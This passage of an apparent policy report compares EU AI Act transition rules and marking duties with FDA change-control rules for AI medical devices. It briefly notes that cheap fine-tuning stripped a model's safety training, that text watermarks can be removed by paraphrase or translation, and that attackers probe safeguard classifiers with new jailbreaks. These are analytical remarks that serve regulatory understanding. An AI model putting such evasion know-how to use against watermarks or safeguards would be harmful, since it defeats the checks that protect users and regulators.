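The deadline applies to a "model", a word the European Commission uses more broadly than developers do. For the Commission, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run that gives it its general abilities. Everything the same provider later builds on that run, before or after release, is part of the same model. The later versions of GPT-6 that OpenAI plans to build on one base would all be a single model under this reading.

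The guidelines add that the August 2027 deadline covers an older model "throughout [its] entire lifecycle". They don't discuss successors by name, but together the two rules imply that a new version inherits the later deadline if it shares a base with a version released in time. For an invented company, that works out as follows:

| Release | Base | Date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | First pretraining run | June 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
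| Version 2, with much more reinforcement learning | First pretraining run | March 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Version 3 | Second pretraining run | May 2026 | On release |

Version 2 could be far more capable than version 1 and still have the later deadline. An earlier draft would have limited this effect. As Orrick explains, the draft allowed a provider's own modifications, including fine-tuning, to create a new model, and the final text does not. Outsiders will find it hard to check a claim to the later deadline, since developers often don't say which versions share a base. (The Code of Practice's discount for similarly safe models is a separate matter and doesn't depend on a shared base.)

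The broad definition also requires the provider to keep one set of documents up to date for every version and to keep a running total of the computing used for training. If pretraining took 8 × 10^24 operations and later reinforcement learning adds 3 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Even models built on different bases can share some compliance work. A company may write one copyright policy for all its models, and the Commission accepts that some safety measures can be developed once and applied to each of them. In the cost formula, this shared work belongs to D, while the risk assessment recurs for each model.

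### The one-third test for outside modifiers

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. In this example, the substitute threshold is a sixth of the real one, so customers can become responsible for a model after using less computation if the developer doesn't disclose the figure.

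Few companies will reach either threshold. Post-training the Think version of Olmo 3 took about 9% as many GPU-hours as training its base model, so an outside company could have repeated all of that post-training without becoming a provider. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify and says the test is mainly meant for the future.

However, compute is a poor guide to danger. Fine-tuning that cost $0.20 undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, and a compute threshold would never catch a change that small. Asking whether the systemic risk has changed significantly, which is the Commission's underlying question, might catch it.

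A modifier whose changes exceed the threshold has to document only those changes and the data used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the safety duties for the resulting model. The original developer could make the same changes to its own model without creating a new model.

### High-risk systems and changes in design

Article 111 of the Act sets a more generous rule for older high-risk systems, which must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those dates because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also established that a type and model counts as "already on the market" once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, so the provider can keep selling identical units after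 the deadline without certification.

Selling a hiring tool to a single customer in November 2027 could therefore be enough to exempt sales to hundreds of others in 2028. The exemption has a fixed end date only for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

The Omnibus sets no numerical threshold for a significant change. The recitals of the original Act equate such a change with a "substantial modification", which is roughly one that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. That definition fits exempt systems badly, because many of them never had such an assessment. Correcting a spelling mistake in the hiring tool's menu clearly wouldn't count, and using the tool to decide whom to dismiss probably would.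 Replacing the tool's language model is harder to classify, but it could change which applicants the tool favours, so a cautious provider would assume it counts.

Article 111 doesn't exempt anyone from the Act's prohibitions. Since 2 December 2026, these have included systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban can cover a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards against it are inadequate. The Omnibus lists data cleaning, refusal training and output filters as possible safeguards, so the provider can choose among them.

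### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Many older products had to meet this requirement in 2026. According to Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* (2026), the law prescribes no particular method, and regulators take cost and technical limits into account. Spelling correction, basic photo editing and source code are exempt.

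Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) describes three methods:

- The provider attaches a cryptographically signed record of origin to an image, video or audio file, usually in a format called C2PA.
- It hides a pattern in the pixels or sound itself, as Google DeepMind's SynthID does. The pattern can survive cropping, compression and screenshots.
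- For text, it uses a secret key to make the model slightly favour certain words where several would do. A detector with the same key then looks for too many of those words.

The third method needs a fair amount of text. Suppose ordinary writing uses a favoured word half the time and marked writing uses one 60% of the time. In 100 such choices, marked text contains about 60 favoured words, but ordinary text reaches 60 by chance about 3% of the time. In 1,000 choices, marked text contains about 600, and the chance of ordinary text reaching 600 is below one in a billion. A user can still remove the pattern by rewriting the text, translating it into another language and back, or passing it through a model on their own computer.

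Marking is cheap to add to existing models because a provider can do all of it in the deployment stack, where one program can serve every model. If the secret key leaks, however, people could forge the mark for all of those models. Like a safeguard classifier, marking software can't cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

Providers asked for more time, and the Omnibus gave them until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market when the marking duty took effect on 2 August. The European Union explained that providers needed to adapt "without disrupting the market". The final guidance came out on 20 July, so the extension gave them about 19 weeks to prepare instead of 13 days. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extension didn't postpone the Act's other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are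 talking to a machine. Providers don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August, though Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the Commission recommends it where feasible.

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all had the December deadline, according to Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026), but the article doesn't report whether they met it. Under a voluntary code, everything except text should carry at least two layers of marking, and all but the shortest texts should carry a watermark. A service that only attached a record of origin to its images would not meet the code, though it could try to show that its method satisfied the law.

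Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. How well they deter violations depends on whether regulators check compliance. Dagens PS reports that the Swedish telecoms regulator's assignment to check the marking ends on 31 December 2026, four weeks after the deadline. The regulator then becomes part of a new agency, whose instructions don't mention supervision under the AI Act.

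### For and against transition rules

The argument for transition rules is that a company can't change what it did before a law applied. If it discarded its training records in 2023, it can't recover them, and a law without a transition would make its model illegal as soon as the law applied. Its customers would suffer too, as developers who had built products on GPT-4o did when OpenAI announced the model's withdrawal. This argument is strong for training data but much weaker for marking and safeguard classifiers, which a provider can add to a finished model. A transition of a few months seems about right for those.

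The objection to such rules is that they reward companies for releasing early and then changing as little as possible. Agent Liability EU (2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of the Omnibus's delay and Article 111 "a loophole". For systems in the listed fields, the delay gave companies 16 more months to release a product and gain an exemption with no end date.

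The exemption can also discourage makers from repairing the tools that regulators have never examined. Suppose the maker of an exempt hiring tool discovers that it treats older applicants unfairly. The repair costs 3, but if it counts as a significant change, the maker must also do compliance work costing 20. The maker then gains only if the repair is worth more than 23 to it. A competitor that released its tool after the deadline has already done the compliance work, so it gains from the same repair if the repair is worth more than 3.

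For general-purpose models, building on an old base gives companies less extra time to comply, and that time shrinks with each later release. A version released in August 2025 gained up to two years, while one released in February 2027 will gain six months. Few companies would keep an outdated base for that, because their models would be less capable. The greater risk is that a company uses reinforcement learning to make an old base much more capable and has no duty under the Act to assess the result until August 2027.

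The permanent exemption for high-risk systems is the hardest to defend, because it doesn't depend on whether the provider could comply. A company that could meet every requirement within a month gets the same treatment as one that would have to rebuild its product. The European Union justifies the exemption partly by the need to give providers enough time, but a later deadline would do that without exempting them permanently. The Act already sets a 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities, and lawmakers could extend it to systems for private users.

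## Approved AI medical devices and their updates in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the version of each approved AI medical device that is in use, so a manufacturer that wants to make its device safer may need permission again before releasing the change. For AI software, the FDA now lets manufacturers get some of that permission in advance. Device makers face a stricter constraint than makers of exempt hiring tools under the EU AI Act, who may lose their exemption by repairing the tool.

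### Clearance by comparison

The FDA had authorised over 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring such devices after release. Most help radiologists read scans. Nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) route. Under this route, the manufacturer chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

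Suppose the FDA clears product A, which flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A second company then gets product B cleared by comparing it with A, and a third gets product C cleared by comparing it with B. The third company benefits from the two earlier decisions but also depends on the evidence behind them. That evidence can be limited, because the 510(k) route doesn't require manufacturers to test their devices prospectively on people.

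A new kind of device with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

### When a software fix needs a new submission

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) takes manufacturers through roughly these questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, the manufacturer documents it and can release it.
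2. Does it only return the device to the specifications FDA last cleared? The same applies.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version doesn't control, or does preventing such harm require a new or altered safeguard? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new clearance.
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? Again, it probably needs a new clearance.

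A change that significantly affects a device can require a new clearance even if the effect is good. FDA says that a manufacturer probably needs one for a change meant to reduce a known risk or made in response to reports of harm. A company that retrains a cancer detector because it misses too many tumours would therefore usually need a new clearance, but a company that only puts a new logo on every screen would not.

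The FDA is cautious about changes to safeguards because a change can weaken them. In one of its examples, a surgical robot stops moving when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The manufacturer raises the limit to prevent unnecessary stops and concludes from its own analysis that the new limit is safe. The manufacturer still needs a new clearance because the limit protects patients from serious injury.

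Similar bugs can also lead to different procedures. In an FDA example, a laboratory analyser mixes new records with old ones. If the specification was correct but the code didn't follow it, the manufacturer can fix the code and document the fix. If the specification was wrong, the manufacturer has to change it as well and go on to question 3.

Fixing a trained model's faults rarely qualifies for the easier procedure, which is for changes that restore a device to its specification. A detector cleared at 90% sensitivity is expected to miss one case in ten, so retraining it to miss fewer improves on its specification.

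When manufacturers change a device, they must compare it with the version FDA last cleared, counting the cumulative effect of all changes since then. This limits how far small updates can move the device away from that version before the next clearance, which sets a new baseline.

### The predetermined change control plan

In December 2022, Congress gave FDA the power to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a plan for AI software, and the current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts:

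- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states whether software or staff will make them, how often, and whether every copy of the device will get the same update.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

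If an update fails a test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and leave the device unchanged. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has such a plan. FDA authorised the plan with the original device through the De Novo route. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under it, using older names for the first two parts of the plan. The process was roughly as follows:

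1. The developers divided their data so that no patient appeared in both the training set and the test set.
2. They retrained and tuned the model, then evaluated it on the locked test set.
3. The update had to meet the same statistical targets as the original device for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly rules out).
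4. The developers also had to show that the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

The fourth step matters because an update can meet a fixed target and still be worse than the previous version. If the target for sensitivity were 70% and the previous version reached 78%, an update that reached 74% would pass the third step. Comparing the two versions' results within each group of patients makes such a decline easier to catch.

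### Costs that move and costs that disappear

Under a plan, the manufacturer must decide which changes it will want, design the tests and choose the pass marks before it has the new data. This early work adds to D, the one-off development cost. The plan removes the cost of a new submission for each planned change and the wait for FDA's decision. Retraining (R) and retesting (E) remain, because FDA expects the manufacturer to produce the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keep it on file. The manufacturer must also update the labelling, inform users and monitor the device.

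Suppose a plan costs 6 to prepare and get authorised, each update costs 2 to train and test, and each new submission costs 4. For four updates, the totals are:

| | No plan | Plan covers all four updates | Plan covers one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Retraining and testing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| New submissions | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 24 | 14 | 26 |

The plan saves money only if it covers at least two of the updates. Leaving aside the value of releasing repairs sooner, a company that can't predict what it will need to repair may do better without a plan.

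Most makers of AI devices don't use change plans, according to research led by Patryk Dabek and reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a "missed opportunity". One reason may be that changes are hard to predict. Another may be that a company must make a new submission and get permission to add a plan to an older device.

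### What a plan can't cover

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. FDA also generally expects it to stay within the authorised indications, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. FDA's hypothetical examples show where the limits fall:

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin of the original | Claiming that it can now predict a crisis before it begins |
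| Software for skin lesions | Use on two more smartphones with suitable cameras | Use with a thermal camera, or by patients instead of clinicians |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for a group of patients named in the plan | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

In the ventilator example, the manufacturer makes a planned change but has to use a different method to establish the correct answers for its test data. FDA had agreed to the original method as well as the change, so the permission no longer applies.

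A plan therefore gives little help with an unexpected danger. A manufacturer that discovers an unforeseen fault, or needs a kind of safeguard that the plan didn't describe, will probably have to make a new submission. Changing the plan generally requires one too. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

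### Recalls along chains of equivalence

Two studies published in *JAMA* in January 2023 examined whether problems recur along chains of predicates. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues, looked at 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA reserves this class for faults with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The study found that 44.1% of the devices had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall. MedTech Dive gives the number as 56, which implies that the percentage covers about 127 devices, presumably those whose predicates the researchers could identify.

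The 44.1% is the share of recalled devices that had a recalled predicate, not the chance that a device with a recalled predicate will be recalled. It shows an increased risk only if recalled predicates are less common among devices that weren't recalled. Kadakia and colleagues did conclude that using a recalled predicate carried a "substantially higher risk of a subsequent Class I recall".

The other study, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023), examined how predicates' characteristics related to later recalls. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled. If the average risk were 5%, theirs would be about 9%. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, perhaps because serious faults in an older product have had more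 time to emerge.

Neither result proves that the new devices inherited a defect. Some kinds of device, such as those that keep patients alive, may have more serious recalls, and manufacturers compare them with others of the same kind. A manufacturer may also have corrected the predicate's fault before copying the rest of its design. Both studies cover medical devices in general, most of which contain no AI, so their figures shouldn't be applied directly to AI software.

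The rules still allow a recalled device to serve as a predicate. Joseph Ross of Yale told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing this loophole would improve safety and require action by Congress.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recent studies of AI devices have focused more on missing clinical evidence than on faulty predicates. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. The share recalled will probably rise, because many of the devices were still new. Only 13 of the 43 had reported a clinical performance study.

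*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched AI devices with FDA's recall records in November 2024. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls per device and larger recalls. *PROACTIVE-AI* later used the same data to predict recalls and found that the number of patients in clinical trials was the most informative variable. This is weaker confirmation than a new sample would provide, but *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also linked missing clinical studies to a higher risk of recall.

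These are associations, and companies that skip clinical studies may be less careful in other ways. Still, the associations make it more plausible that comparing new devices with earlier ones can carry weak evidence forward. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that gaps in evidence spread through chains of predicates, many of which lack rigorous validation. A new device can match its predicate on every measure in the submission even if nobody has shown that the predicate helps patients.

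### Approving changes in advance

The main argument for change plans is that they get improvements to patients sooner. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, repeated submissions could create bottlenecks that delay beneficial updates. For example, if a planned retraining would prevent 10 missed diagnoses a month, a three-month wait for clearance would mean 30 more.

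FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each update made under a plan with both the original device and the previous version, to guard against drift. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate in a 510(k) submission must by law use the version FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This stops companies from building on updates that FDA hasn't reviewed, but a safety improvement made under the plan doesn't raise the standard for competitors until FDA clears the improved device in a later submission.

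The argument against plans is that FDA approves a method for updating a device without seeing the updates themselves. The agency can judge whether a test is sensible, but not whether it will miss a fault in a future model. An error in the protocol can affect every update, as an error in a shared grader can affect several language models. For example, if the test data contain few older patients, each new version could pass while becoming less reliable for them.

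Monitoring may not reveal such a decline. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual deterioration, because manufacturers don't have to report it. The recall studies can't show whether plans make updates safer, because most manufacturers don't use such plans.

Plans seem well suited to narrow, measurable improvements, such as fewer false alarms from a monitor. They are a poor substitute for review when a change introduces a new kind of risk, and FDA already excludes most such changes from these plans.

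### How far the comparison with language models reaches

A typical AI medical device has one intended use, a known kind of input and a defined group of patients. Its developers can usually compare its answers with a reference diagnosis and summarise its accuracy with a few error rates. A general-purpose model writes code, discusses medication and operates a browser, often for the same user. No short list of test thresholds covers all of these tasks, and a change meant for one task can affect the others.

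New abilities gained through an update are harder to restrict in a language model than in a medical device. In the FDA's intensive-care example, retraining incidentally enables the monitor to predict a crisis. The manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new submission, and hospitals have no authorised way to use it in the meantime. But when a language model becomes better at planning cyberattacks, its users can try the new ability whether or not the developer mentions it.

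Developers of language models also have more freedom to make emergency repairs. OpenAI did not need permission to change GPT-4o's system prompt or roll back the April 2025 update. Under FDA's rules, a device manufacturer could probably restore the last cleared version without a new submission, but a new instruction meant to prevent serious harm would probably need clearance first, unless a plan already covered it.

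The comparison with medical devices works better for a safeguard classifier than for the model it protects. A classifier that blocks requests about chemical weapons has one purpose and two main error rates. Its developer could commit in advance to retraining it on new jailbreaks, and to releasing the update only if it blocks at least as many known attacks as the original and refuses no more than 0.1% of harmless requests. But people trying to get past a classifier look for attacks its tests missed, whereas a lung disease doesn't change to avoid detection. The developer would therefore have to keep adding new attacks to the tests, and passing them all would still be weaker evidence than passing the equivalent tests is for a medical device.
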